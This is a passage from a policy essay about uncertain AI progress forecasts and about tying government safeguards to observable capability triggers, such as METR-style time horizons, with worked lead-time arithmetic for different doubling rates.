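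The two positions are compatible for many decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that AI would, within the next few years, advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Either figure is high enough to justify working out a response in advance, but a government can't use either to decide when to put that response into effect.

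RAND's review recommends basing triggers for changing plans on what AI can observably do. If an AI system completes software projects that take people several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, planners should drop the assumptions behind their slower scenarios. Different policies need different triggers. Dangerous abilities should trigger security measures, while job losses and changes in productivity can trigger help for workers.

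A trigger needs a reliable measurement. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If a rule took effect at 1.5 times, officials would be left arguing about whether progress had reached that threshold. RAND's review recommends following several indicators, and more often than once a year, because each is imperfect.

Triggers still require a forecast, but it covers a shorter period. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and must be ready when the 80% time horizon reaches 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, work has to start when it reaches about 12 hours. If it doubles every four months, work has to start at five hours. Officials who can't tell which trend will continue can choose five hours and accept that they may finish early. They have to forecast the next year of progress, for which there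 is at least some evidence, but not whether human-level AI will arrive in 2027 or 2057.

Even this shorter forecast can fail if AI speeds up its own development. If the horizon doubled every two months, it would grow 64-fold during the year it takes to build the safeguard, so work would have to start while the horizon was still under 40 minutes. The 80% horizon had already reached an hour and a half by the spring of 2026. A government that takes this possibility seriously would therefore need to start now.
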